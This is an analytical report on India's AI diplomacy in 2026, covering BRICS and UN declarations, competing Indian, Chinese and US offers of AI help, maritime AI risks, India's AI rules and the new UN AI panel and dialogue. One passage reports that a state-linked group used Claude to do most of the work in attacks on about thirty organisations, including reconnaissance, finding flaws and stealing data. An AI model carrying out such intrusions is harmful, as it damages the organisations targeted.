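BRICS leaders adopted their own New Delhi Declaration on 12 September, ten days before Jaishankar's Global South meeting. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that Modi opened the summit with the line about the front row of crises and the back row of decision-making, which Jaishankar repeated in New York. Modi also asked for equal participation in setting international rules for AI.

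The BRICS declaration discusses AI in general terms. Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) has one sentence on AI, about its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. The leaders also say that using AI for growth and social welfare is vital to a fair future, especially for the Global South, according to the Chinese news agency's longer summary. In the same summary, they praise the World AI Conference in Shanghai for its contribution to international cooperation.

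In more practical passages nearby, the leaders support voluntary talks on undersea cables, which carry most international data, and note a Chinese proposal for a digital cooperation network with an information portal. They also welcome the start of a centre, set up with the UN's industrial development agency, where members exchange experience of using AI in industry. A Chinese agency chose these passages, so the summary may overstate China's part in the full declaration.

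The BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, a summary of a Japan Times report, adds that the leaders called for cooperation on AI's accessibility, safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability. This is slight evidence about which New Delhi Declaration Jaishankar meant on 25 September. The BRICS text fits his description, but the February text fits better because it has sections called "Democratizing AI Resources" and "Secure and Trusted AI".

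BRICS had made similar statements before. In May 2026, its foreign ministers stressed cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). At the 2025 summit in Brazil, leaders including India's signed a separate declaration on AI governance that set a precedent for Jaishankar's "right of each nation". As D'Auria describes it on the Brazilian presidency's website, the declaration recognised the right of all countries to benefit from AI, develop it and use it.

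Representatives of BRICS members' parliaments returned to the theme in October and backed fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

Modi seemed aware that BRICS announces more than it completes. The presidency changes every year, and he proposed a secure digital register that would record the responsible authority, timetable and progress for each decision. For AI, such a register would probably be more useful than another declaration, since it would show which government had promised which tool and whether anyone was using it.

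Scientists have discussed the most concrete forms of sharing. In June the Indian National Science Academy (INSA) brought together academies from ten countries. *BRICS Science Academies Forge AI Declaration for Global South Cooperation* (2026) lists shared computing, joint data platforms and multilingual models among the topics they discussed. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the academies object that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability. Academies can pool recordings and run joint research without waiting for a summit, but they generally don't control national computing budgets.

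### Indian money, chips and training

India funds projects abroad, and its largest fund at the UN is the $150 million India-UN Development Partnership Fund. The Permanent Mission of India mentions it together with a smaller fund that India runs with Brazil and South Africa, and reports around 93 projects in 66 countries. The Mission names no AI project among them and does not mention either fund in its paragraph on AI.

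If the $150 million had paid for all 93 projects, the average would be $1.6 million per project, enough to cover the Chichewa recordings and about four and a half years of the phone line. The true average is probably lower, because the other fund paid for some of the projects. Even so, India could afford an AI service of this size. But there is no decision to use the money this way, and no plan for when it runs out.

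India could also lend chips from the IndiaAI Mission's underused pool. One per cent of the pool, about 380 chips, could host 190 services the size of Malawi's phone line, and would cost India $4.3 million a year at the average bid of Rs 115 per chip per hour. Lending them would give the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI some substance. So far the government has preferred to let suppliers sell the idle hours.

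Training is the help India is best placed to give. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras opened a campus in Zanzibar, Tanzania, in late 2023 with degrees in data science and AI. Its graduates can run Indian models, Chinese models or their own. But a campus takes years to train a small number of people, and richer countries will try to hire the best of them.

During the UN week, India also presented its AI and digital systems to foreign ministers from Jamaica, Suriname and Ghana, according to a press release in Deccan Chronicle's *India’s AI and Digital Innovations Take Centre Stage at India Day* (2026). Of the three, only Suriname has endorsed the February declaration. Events like this can lead to projects, but they mostly showcase technology rather than transfer it.

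IANS reports that on 22 September Jaishankar recommended the International Solar Alliance and the Coalition for Disaster Resilient Infrastructure as alternatives to relying on the North for climate policy, but he did not propose an equivalent for AI. India helped found both organisations. They are a stronger model than the declaration's AI schemes because they have permanent secretariats whose staff can follow up on late projects, while the AI schemes have no secretariat.

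### The precedent of digital public infrastructure

India has spent several years exporting its digital public infrastructure, but working services have lagged well behind signed agreements. By late 2025, the government said it had agreements with 23 countries on sharing such systems and that its UPI payment system worked in eight countries, including Nepal, Singapore and France. The latter figure overstates UPI's reach, because in several of these countries it mainly lets Indian visitors pay in shops.

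Building a domestic payment system takes longer. Namibia's central bank signed an agreement in May 2024 to build one modelled on India's UPI, but the system had not started when Modi visited in July 2025.

India's most successful export of this kind is probably MOSIP, a free software platform for national identity systems. An institute in Bengaluru began developing it in 2018 with money from charitable foundations. Morocco, the Philippines and Ethiopia have built on it, and each government runs its own copy and keeps its own data. But the software was a small part of the cost, because registering tens of millions of people also takes staff, equipment and network connections. The World Bank committed $350 million to Ethiopia's identity programme, more than twice the size of the India-UN fund.

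AI tools are probably harder than identity software to adapt to another country and keep current. A fingerprint-checking program works much the same in Manila and Addis Ababa, but a speech recogniser has to be trained on each language, and a language model is out of date within a year or two. AI tools are easier to introduce on a small scale, however, because a ministry can try a phone line in one district, while an identity system is of limited use until most people have registered.

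### The Chinese and American offers

Countries that want help with AI can also turn to China. Xi Jinping told the BRICS summit on 13 September that China would lead the creation of an open-source AI zone for members, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). The BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform describes the zone as a community that would help members develop and apply large language models, with seminars and training courses. Xi also invited BRICS members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body that Beijing set up and that has nearly 30 member countries.

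China's greatest advantage is that its best open-weight models are much stronger than India's. Anyone can already download them, so the zone would mainly add training, technical help and closer ties with Chinese developers. However, members can't be sure of getting the next models. The same summary mentions official Chinese commentary in favour of restricting access to the most powerful features, and a month after the summit Beijing proposed the export controls described earlier.

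The BRICS leaders' declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's proposal. Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, calls the proposal technology diplomacy and notes that India had yet to respond. India has good reasons to hesitate about joining a community led by its main Asian rival, even though Sarvam earns much of its income from Chinese models.

The United States offers a more complete product. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Selected packages can get federal loans and guarantees. At the February summit American officials also announced a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps whose volunteers would help partner countries use American AI.

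| Offer | Main contents | What the recipient can keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Open models, language tools, training, experience with public digital systems | Downloaded models and software | Little money and weaker general models |
| China | Strong open-weight models, courses, membership of a new organisation | Downloaded models | Beijing may limit later releases |
| United States | Packages from chips to applications, with government finance | Installed chips | Washington can restrict closed models and new chips |

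At the BRICS summit, Modi warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (Dash, 2026, *BRICS Summit 2026*). The phrase fits both American chip controls and China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need.

India's offer makes the most sense as an addition to the other two. A ministry in Lilongwe could run a Chinese model on American chips, connect it to an identity system built on Indian software, and send its engineers to Zanzibar. Sarvam's Token Factory already combines Chinese models with mostly American chips. Jaishankar took a similar view in New York, writing in IANS's *Global South's voice will continue to matter amidst geopolitical fragmentation, conflicts* (2026) that the world "will not be defined by binary choices" and that countries will choose by interests, values and trust.

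### Do these countries want the same things?

Critics of Global South solidarity can point out that the group includes both the United Arab Emirates, which has the world's highest rate of AI use, and Malawi, which has one of the lower rates. Oil states can afford chips and want Washington's permission to buy them. Poorer countries want cheap services, and Malaysia wants better terms for hosting data centres. BRICS decides by consensus, so a single member can block a joint text. In May its foreign ministers failed to agree on one because of differences over the Middle East, according to Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026), and India issued its own statement as host.

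Members also differ over AI itself. At the September summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he also wanted compulsory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that get stronger as models do, and "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. These proposals go well beyond the voluntary schemes in India's February declaration, which South Africa has not endorsed. They are also the clearest request from a possible recipient, and they include investment as well as tools.

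The best reply to this objection is that sharing tools requires much less agreement than a common foreign policy. A disagreement between Iran and the Emirates about a war need not stop engineers in Kolkata and Dhaka from improving the same Bengali speech recogniser. Small groups that share a language, crop or disease are likely to get further than a bloc of eleven governments. The objection is much stronger against joint rules or a jointly owned computer, because someone has to decide whose needs come first.

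### Leadership, markets and a new dependence

India also benefits from sharing its AI tools. It wants votes for its Security Council candidature and customers for its companies. A ministry that builds its phone line on Sarvam's models, for example, may later pay Sarvam for support. China and the United States also benefit from sharing their tools. A commercial motive can help the recipient, because a company that expects more business has a reason to keep the software working after diplomats turn to other matters. But it harms the recipient when a tool is free at first and the ministry can't switch to another once the price rises.

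A country could also exchange dependence on the North for dependence on India. A ministry in Kathmandu that used DeepSeek through Sarvam, for example, would rely on India for access, China for new versions and the United States for the chips. Nepal has particular reason to consider its dependence on India, because in 2015 and 2016 it ran short of fuel for months when trucks stopped crossing the border. Nepal's government accused New Delhi of a blockade, but India denied it and blamed protests on the Nepali side.

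Having several suppliers reduces this risk only if the ministry can switch between them. Before signing, it could ask the Indian side to disconnect for a week and see whether its own engineers can keep the phone line working.

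## The risks he named and India's way of handling them

Jaishankar was most specific about the risks of AI on 25 September, at the session on maritime security that he co-chaired with Gerapetritis. He raised his other worry, that misuse of AI worsens bias, in one sentence of his address to the Assembly the next day. India has binding rules on synthetic media and personal data, but its rules for AI models are mostly voluntary.

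### The session with Greece

In a post on X quoted by IANS, Jaishankar wrote that AI can help governments watch sea traffic, find people in the water, respond to disasters, spot suspicious behaviour and make ports more resilient. It can also help attackers do reconnaissance, map a target's weak points and run cyber operations against ships, communication networks and undersea infrastructure such as cables.

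The uses and the dangers overlap a good deal. Software that detects a ship loitering over a cable needs data on where the cables are and which ships normally cross them, and an attacker could use the same data to find where nobody is watching. This makes it hard to ban the dangerous software and keep the useful kind. Jaishankar's remedies concern conduct rather than the software itself. He called the UN Charter and international law, including the law of the sea, "essential frameworks", and asked for more transparency, confidence-building, technical cooperation and sharing of skills and good practice.

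Gerapetritis wanted much more. He called for international rules on AI licensing, supervision and penalties, and an international monitoring body, according to *Γεραπετρίτης στον ΟΗΕ* (2026), a report by the Greek broadcaster Skai. The news site Lykavitos (2026) quotes him warning against "the illusion" that AI companies can regulate themselves. Greece belongs to the European Union, which already has a binding AI law, so it would have less to change at home than India.

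On the same day, Jaishankar signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, the Milwaukee Sun reports. Its parties must criminalise offences such as breaking into computers and help one another collect electronic evidence. India will be bound by the treaty only once it ratifies it. The treaty could help police pursue a gang that used AI to shut down a port's cranes, but it would do little about a government that ordered the same attack.

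### One damaged cable

Jaishankar also wrote that increasing autonomy at sea "raises questions of attribution, accountability & escalation" and leaves less time for decisions. Suppose an uncrewed survey vessel 100 kilometres off Mumbai drags its equipment across a data cable and breaks the cable. A company in one country owns the vessel, it sails under the flag of a second, and staff in a third supervise it by satellite.

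Attribution means working out who caused the damage and whether they meant to. The navigation software may have failed, someone may have fed it false GPS signals, or the owner may have cut the cable on a government's orders. All of these could look the same from the shore. Police can question the sailors on a crewed ship, but for an uncrewed vessel the best evidence is its log, which is more exact than a sailor's memory but is probably on a server that the owner controls. An accident is the most likely explanation, since fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 faults that the cable industry counts each year.

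Even when investigators know what happened, they may be unable to hold anyone accountable. On Christmas Day 2024, the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor through the Gulf of Finland and damaged a power cable and four data cables. Finland prosecuted three of the ship's officers. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage had occurred outside Finnish territorial waters, where the law of the sea leaves prosecution for such accidents to the flag state or the officers' own countries.

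The vessel off Mumbai has no officers on board to arrest. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has partly addressed this problem with its first safety code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The code expects every such ship to have a human master, who may be ashore, but it is voluntary for now and does not apply to warships.

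Escalation is the risk that one side's response provokes a stronger one. Suppose the navy then sees a second vessel of the same type 20 kilometres from another cable, moving towards it at 10 knots and due to arrive in about 65 minutes. India would destroy a foreign ship without cause if the navy sank it and the first break was an accident, but would lose another cable if the navy waited and the owner was hostile.

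The short deadline makes all of this harder. Investigators with a few weeks could compare the log with satellite images, but in 65 minutes they would depend largely on software that estimates whether the vessel is behaving suspiciously. Suppose the software monitors 10,000 cable crossings a month, of which one is hostile. If it catches 95% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms a month and about one correct alarm. An officer who has a minute to approve the software's advice can't check it properly, so it is unclear whether the officer, the commander or the supplier should answer for a mistake. There may also be no time to call the flag state, which might be able to stop the vessel.

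However, AI can also give a navy more time to decide. If it spots the second vessel at 200 kilometres, the navy has almost eleven hours. A broken cable also rarely requires an instant military response, because operators can usually reroute much of the traffic while they wait for a repair ship.

The danger is greatest where governments already expect an attack. In October a commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened internet cables in the Strait of Hormuz, according to IANS's *AI, maritime security priorities in India's pursuit of UNSC election* (2026). If an anchor had broken a cable there the following week, the damage could easily have looked deliberate.

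Some of Jaishankar's remedies would help in such a case. Transparency could mean a public register that lists the master of each uncrewed vessel. Confidence-building could mean a hotline between navies, or regular meetings like those the United States and the Soviet Union held under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Since 2018, India's navy has also hosted a centre near New Delhi that shares information about the Indian Ocean with 12 partners. But Jaishankar proposed no register or hotline in the post, and the Finnish prosecutors' case failed under the same law of the sea that he cited.

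### What has happened so far

Attacks on ships have repeatedly killed Indian sailors in 2026, but there is little sign that AI was responsible. At another meeting on 25 September, India and Liberia launched a group of countries concerned with such attacks. Jaishankar described four attacks since mid-July, which killed six Indians and left a seventh missing, according to IANS's *In New York, EAM Jaishankar spotlights India's concerns over attacks on seafarers* (2026). In *Securing the maritime digital battleground*, Malhotra (2026) describes drone strikes on two chemical tankers off Romania in October and a criminal group's theft of data from 38 maritime and logistics organisations through one software supplier, but does not attribute either to AI.

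Autonomy is spreading, though. In October 2025 Ukraine's security service presented a new version of Sea Baby, its uncrewed attack boat, with software that helps tell friend from foe, although people still steer it remotely. A year later the British minister Chris Elmore told the Security Council that uncrewed weapons are increasingly available to armed groups as well as states, according to Newsroom America's *UK Sets Out Three Priorities for Emerging Technologies in Maritime Security* (2026).

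Better evidence supports Jaishankar's warning about cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, including reconnaissance, finding flaws and stealing data. Some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work, and the group got into only a few of its targets. Anthropic did not mention shipping companies among the targets, but the campaign closely followed the steps Jaishankar listed. AI models have become much better at hacking since then.

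AI also has benefits. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Paolo and colleagues used it to find ships in satellite images and estimated that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking systems, so a coastguard that relied on those systems alone would miss them.

### India's votes on military AI

India has resisted international action on autonomous weapons, although these weapons raise all the problems Jaishankar described. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against the resolution, although it mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and banned nothing. A year later India abstained when 166 states voted for a resolution that set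 up consultations in New York.

Indian diplomats argue that autonomous weapons should be discussed in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that a binding treaty would be premature. The choice of forum is reasonable, because the main military powers take part there and a treaty without them would change little. But the Geneva talks, which began in 2014, require consensus and had produced no treaty by the end of 2025.

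India also did not endorse the weaker, non-binding texts from the international conferences on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, though it attended both. Its government probably does not want to limit its options while China and Pakistan keep theirs. Since October 2024, the Indian armed forces have had their own framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, which covers reliability, security, transparency, fairness and privacy. The framework is useful to Indian commanders buying software but does little to reassure foreign commanders.

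On 29 October 2026, India's ambassador to the UN, P. Harish, told the Security Council that AI and maritime security are priorities for India's candidature. He said technology must make the seas "safer, not more contested" and offered cooperation, citing the information centre as an example. In IANS's account, he proposed no limits on autonomous weapons. Endorsing one of the voluntary texts would be an easy way for India to practise the transparency that Jaishankar recommended.

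### Misuse, bias and respect

Jaishankar's warning about misuse may have been about prejudice between peoples, as IANS's account also suggests. If so, he may have been thinking of propaganda that turns one people against another, or of foreign models that repeat crude stereotypes about Indians.

AI-made propaganda circulates in the region. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video in which a Pakistani general admitted losing two aircraft drew about 700,000 views. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, later examined 1,326 AI-made images and videos attacking Muslims. They came from 297 public accounts, mostly in India, and attracted 27.3 million interactions over two years.

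These numbers show that such material can reach many people, but not how common it is, because the researchers searched specifically for it. Garimella and Chauchard took a broader sample for *Nature* in 2024. Of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages from users in Uttar Pradesh, only about 1% contained AI-generated content. They collected the messages in 2023, when convincing fake video was harder to make, so the share may well be higher now.

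Jaishankar talked about respect between nations, but much of this propaganda sets Indians against each other, and politicians make some of it. In September 2025 the Assam branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party, Modi and Jaishankar's party, posted an AI-generated video depicting Muslims taking over the state if the party lost power.

Models can also repeat prejudice when nobody is trying to misuse them. In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* tested GPT-5 on 105 sentences about caste, each with a blank to fill with either "Brahmin", the highest caste group, or "Dalit", the group once called untouchable. The model picked the stereotypical answer 80 times. Newer models may do better, but checking them requires Indian questions. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, has pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks for such tests, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation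 talks* (2026).

### What is binding in India

In March 2024 India's IT ministry told companies to get permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. Startups and investors objected, and the ministry withdrew the demand within two weeks.

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 take a much lighter approach. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. The committee that drafted them concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws cover many harms. It recommended voluntary commitments by companies, a national database of AI incidents and a group to coordinate the ministries.

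The strictest AI-specific rules concern synthetic media. Since 20 February 2026, services that let people make or share realistic AI-generated pictures, sound or video have had to label them. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or an authorised official orders them to. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

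These rules probably help most when an ordinary user shares a fake made with a mainstream product. A determined propagandist can use an open-weight model that adds no label, or remove the label. The three-hour deadline also creates a problem much like the one Jaishankar described at sea. A platform has so little time to judge whether an order is lawful that it will tend to obey, and it may take down legitimate satire along with the fakes.

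| Measure | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media rules, February 2026 | Binding | Labels and removal of unlawful content |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Binding, but most duties start in May 2027 | Companies' and the state's use of personal data |
| Cyber incident directions, 2022 | Binding | Reports within six hours, including attacks on AI systems |
| AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Voluntary | Principles and advice for developers and users of AI |
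| AI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | No power to compel companies | Research and tools for testing |

The AI Safety Institute is a network of universities and other partners without a large central laboratory. In two rounds, the IndiaAI Mission selected 13 projects for its safety programme, on subjects such as deepfake detection, privacy, auditing and gender bias in language models for farming. Several would be useful for a public service like the farmers' phone line. But the mission's five-year budget for safe and trusted AI is Rs 20.46 crore (about $2.3 million), or 0.2% of the total outlay.

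### The argument over testing frontier models

Two days before the session with Greece, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that recent incidents involving AI agents had renewed a debate in India over binding oversight and independent testing of frontier systems. A Hindustan Times opinion article calls for a safety institute in its title, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). India has already announced one, but $2.3 million would pay for only a small team of specialists who probe models for dangerous abilities, and Indian officials have no general power to make a foreign developer submit a model for testing. The article's picture caption warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

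The government sees less urgency. In Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), IT ministry sources say that they are concerned about safety but that companies must already report incidents. They probably meant the 2022 directions, which cover an attack on an Indian hospital's chatbot but don't clearly cover a foreign laboratory's discovery that its unreleased model can break into power grids.

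The ministry's focus on applications makes sense for many of the harms Indians are likely to face. If the farmers' phone line gives wrong answers in Kannada, the cause may be the speech recogniser or the payment records, and a laboratory test of the language model would miss both. India also has no frontier developer to supervise, and it would be expensive to repeat the tests that foreign institutes and companies already run on the leading models.

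The argument is much weaker for the cyber operations that Jaishankar warned about. An attacker abroad can use a frontier model against an Indian port even if nobody in India uses that model. The plan Business Standard reported in November, to steer defence bodies away from foreign frontier models, might protect their secrets but wouldn't stop anyone from using those models against them.

Indian officials have already seen that India needs such models for its own defence. In July a senior official said that India was in talks with the United States about access to Project Glasswing, to test the security of the country's critical digital infrastructure, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). India could not do this work equally well with its own models, and it needed help from both Washington and Anthropic. A stronger institute would at least let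 Indian officials judge for themselves which models pose a threat and which systems to repair first, though it would not remove that dependence.

Indian testers could concentrate on what foreign institutes are likely to miss, such as whether safeguards that work in English fail in Bengali, or how well a model can attack software that only Indian banks and ports use. This would cost far less than a full programme of frontier testing, and it would give India something to contribute when Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, asks for wider consultation on safety rules.

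The ministry may be reconsidering. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. The ministry still had not published it on 6 December and attributed the delay to further developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

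## How states take part in UN decisions on AI

Indian law has little power over AI models built in California or Hangzhou, so India and other developing countries also want a say in decisions made elsewhere. In New York, Jaishankar complained that the Global South sits "in the back row of decision-making". That fairly describes the Security Council, whose five permanent members include no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, but it fits the UN's work on AI less well. Since 2025 the UN has set up a scientific panel with members from every region and a yearly forum where every government can speak. Neither body can make rules or supply countries with chips.

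### From the Global Digital Compact to two new bodies

On 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, as part of the broader Pact for the Future. In the compact, they committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. *The artificial intelligence we want*, published by UNRIC, a UN information office in Europe, traces both ideas to an expert advisory group that reported the same year.

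Costa Rica and Spain then led talks on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts both bodies to civilian AI, so they cannot take up autonomous weapons or the military part of Jaishankar's discussions with Greece.

Governments launched the Dialogue at a meeting in September 2025, but its first full session came in July 2026, more than 21 months after the Compact. That pace is normal for diplomacy but slow compared with AI development. The Panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means three to five doublings over those 21 months.

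### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call for candidates. More than 2,600 people came forward, and three UN bodies reviewed them, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. A government could nominate people but could not appoint them itself. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

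The Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and 72 states not voting. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. The delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind". India also appeals to sovereignty, but it wants governments to run the UN's work on AI, whereas the United States would prefer the UN not to work on AI at all.

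The table sorts the members by nationality into the UN's regional groups. The last group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

| Regional group | UN member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia–Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |

If each group's seats were proportional to its number of states, the Western group would have six members instead of 15. Africa's share of the seats is about the same as its share of the world's population, but the Asia–Pacific group has more than half of the world's people and only a quarter of the seats.

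The balance looks worse by residence. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found that nine members are based in the United States and only three in Africa. One of those three, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The UN's *Panel Members* also lists one employee each from Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Residence is an imperfect measure, since a Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know a great deal about Senegal's needs, but it does show where the research jobs are.

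The Panel has one Indian member, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He also chaired the committee that drafted India's AI Governance Guidelines, according to IIT Madras' *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*. He serves in a personal capacity and takes no instructions from the Indian government, but he knows India's approach first-hand.

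The Panel must produce one report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It assesses existing research and does not run its own experiments. The resolution gives it no power to demand documents from a company or to test a model, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN's climate panel follows a similar formula, but governments approve its summary line by line. The AI Panel is more independent because its report needs no such approval.

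The UN has to supply staff "within existing resources", so the new work competes with existing work at an organisation that is short of money. The Assembly also invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, partly to pay the travel costs of delegates from developing countries. Companies that the Panel writes about may therefore help to fund it, but donors must make their contributions public.

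The Panel's first report, published in July, puts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The report attributes the AI divide both to unequal access and to countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. This is close to Jaishankar's complaint, but the Panel made no recommendations, including on sharing compute or power.

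India wants the Panel to keep to this role. In June, its ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni (whom the Indian agencies call P. Harish), asked the Panel's co-chairs for "strict adherence" to the mandate, no "policy prescription", and as much attention to AI's benefits to developing countries as to its risks (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

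There is a good case for not letting the Panel tell governments what to do. If it did, they would fight much harder over who sits on it, and the United States would have a stronger case for ignoring it. But this restriction also has a drawback for the countries India speaks for, because it keeps the Panel from prescribing help with AI.

### The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civic groups take part alongside governments. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary in their own name, so no government has to agree to it.

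The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives more than 170. Between 20 and 30 member states seem not to have attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations. Attendance was much broader than at the meetings where rich countries usually discuss AI.

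Six months of consultations brought in over 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first among the topics. Most other groups put safety first.

The speeches followed the same pattern. An automatic transcript of the second day, the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, records Indonesia's minister summing up her country's view as "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said that every nation "should chart its own AI path", a position very close to the one Jaishankar would take in September. She added that countries should also honour international consensus, a condition missing from his reported remarks, and called inclusion without investment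 "an empty promise".

India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, spoke the same afternoon. IANS's *India remains committed to shaping an AI future that is safe* (2026) reports that he thought AI governance should rest on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. Singh also argued that the Global South cannot participate meaningfully until countries close the gaps in capacity. In the transcript, he calls the Dialogue "a deciding forum", but it makes no decisions under the resolution, so he was either expressing a hope or misspeaking.

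Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke at the meeting, although Aneja and Gupta criticise the absence of the United States. She told delegates that voluntary cooperation with industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. The United States sent an adviser while many poorer countries sent ministers, which probably reflects how much each expected from the meeting.

The main product was the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI holds promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access; gaps in infrastructure, data and skills determine who benefits; human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout; and nobody can govern AI alone. A government could accept all four without changing any of its policies, although the emphasis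 on capacity suggests that developing countries influenced the text.

Civic groups were less satisfied. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complained that they had few chances to engage directly with governments, and asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas. African representatives also pointed to high rates of visa refusal, according to Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026).

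### The UN's fund and network for AI capacity

The Compact also asked Guterres to propose voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries. His July 2025 report discussed how each country might reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", as quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The options included philanthropic money, cheap loans, computing credits and shared regional centres. In September 2025 he promised consultations on a fund, and at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, according to UN India.

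In July 2026 Guterres told the Geneva meeting that he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund, according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. Almost two years after the Compact, the fund was still only a proposal. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to do much of the fundraising.

Shared equally among 130 developing countries, $3 billion would come to about $23 million each, enough to run the Malawian phone line described earlier for almost seventy years. But Guterres also said that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, a rate at which companies spend $3 billion in about two days. Even if fully funded, the fund would pay for public services and training but leave frontier AI about as concentrated as it is now.

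The UN's network for AI capacity-building has got further, with more than 20 governments nominating national centres to exchange expertise and widen access to data and compute. Senegal's minister, speaking for the network in Geneva, named India among the countries with a centre. India had also helped earlier, when its ambassador welcomed diplomats to a briefing on the plan in December 2025 (Parvathaneni, 2025, *Briefing on "Towards a Network for Inclusive AI Capacity Development"*). But the network also depends on voluntary contributions, and the minister still appealed for money, experts and partners.

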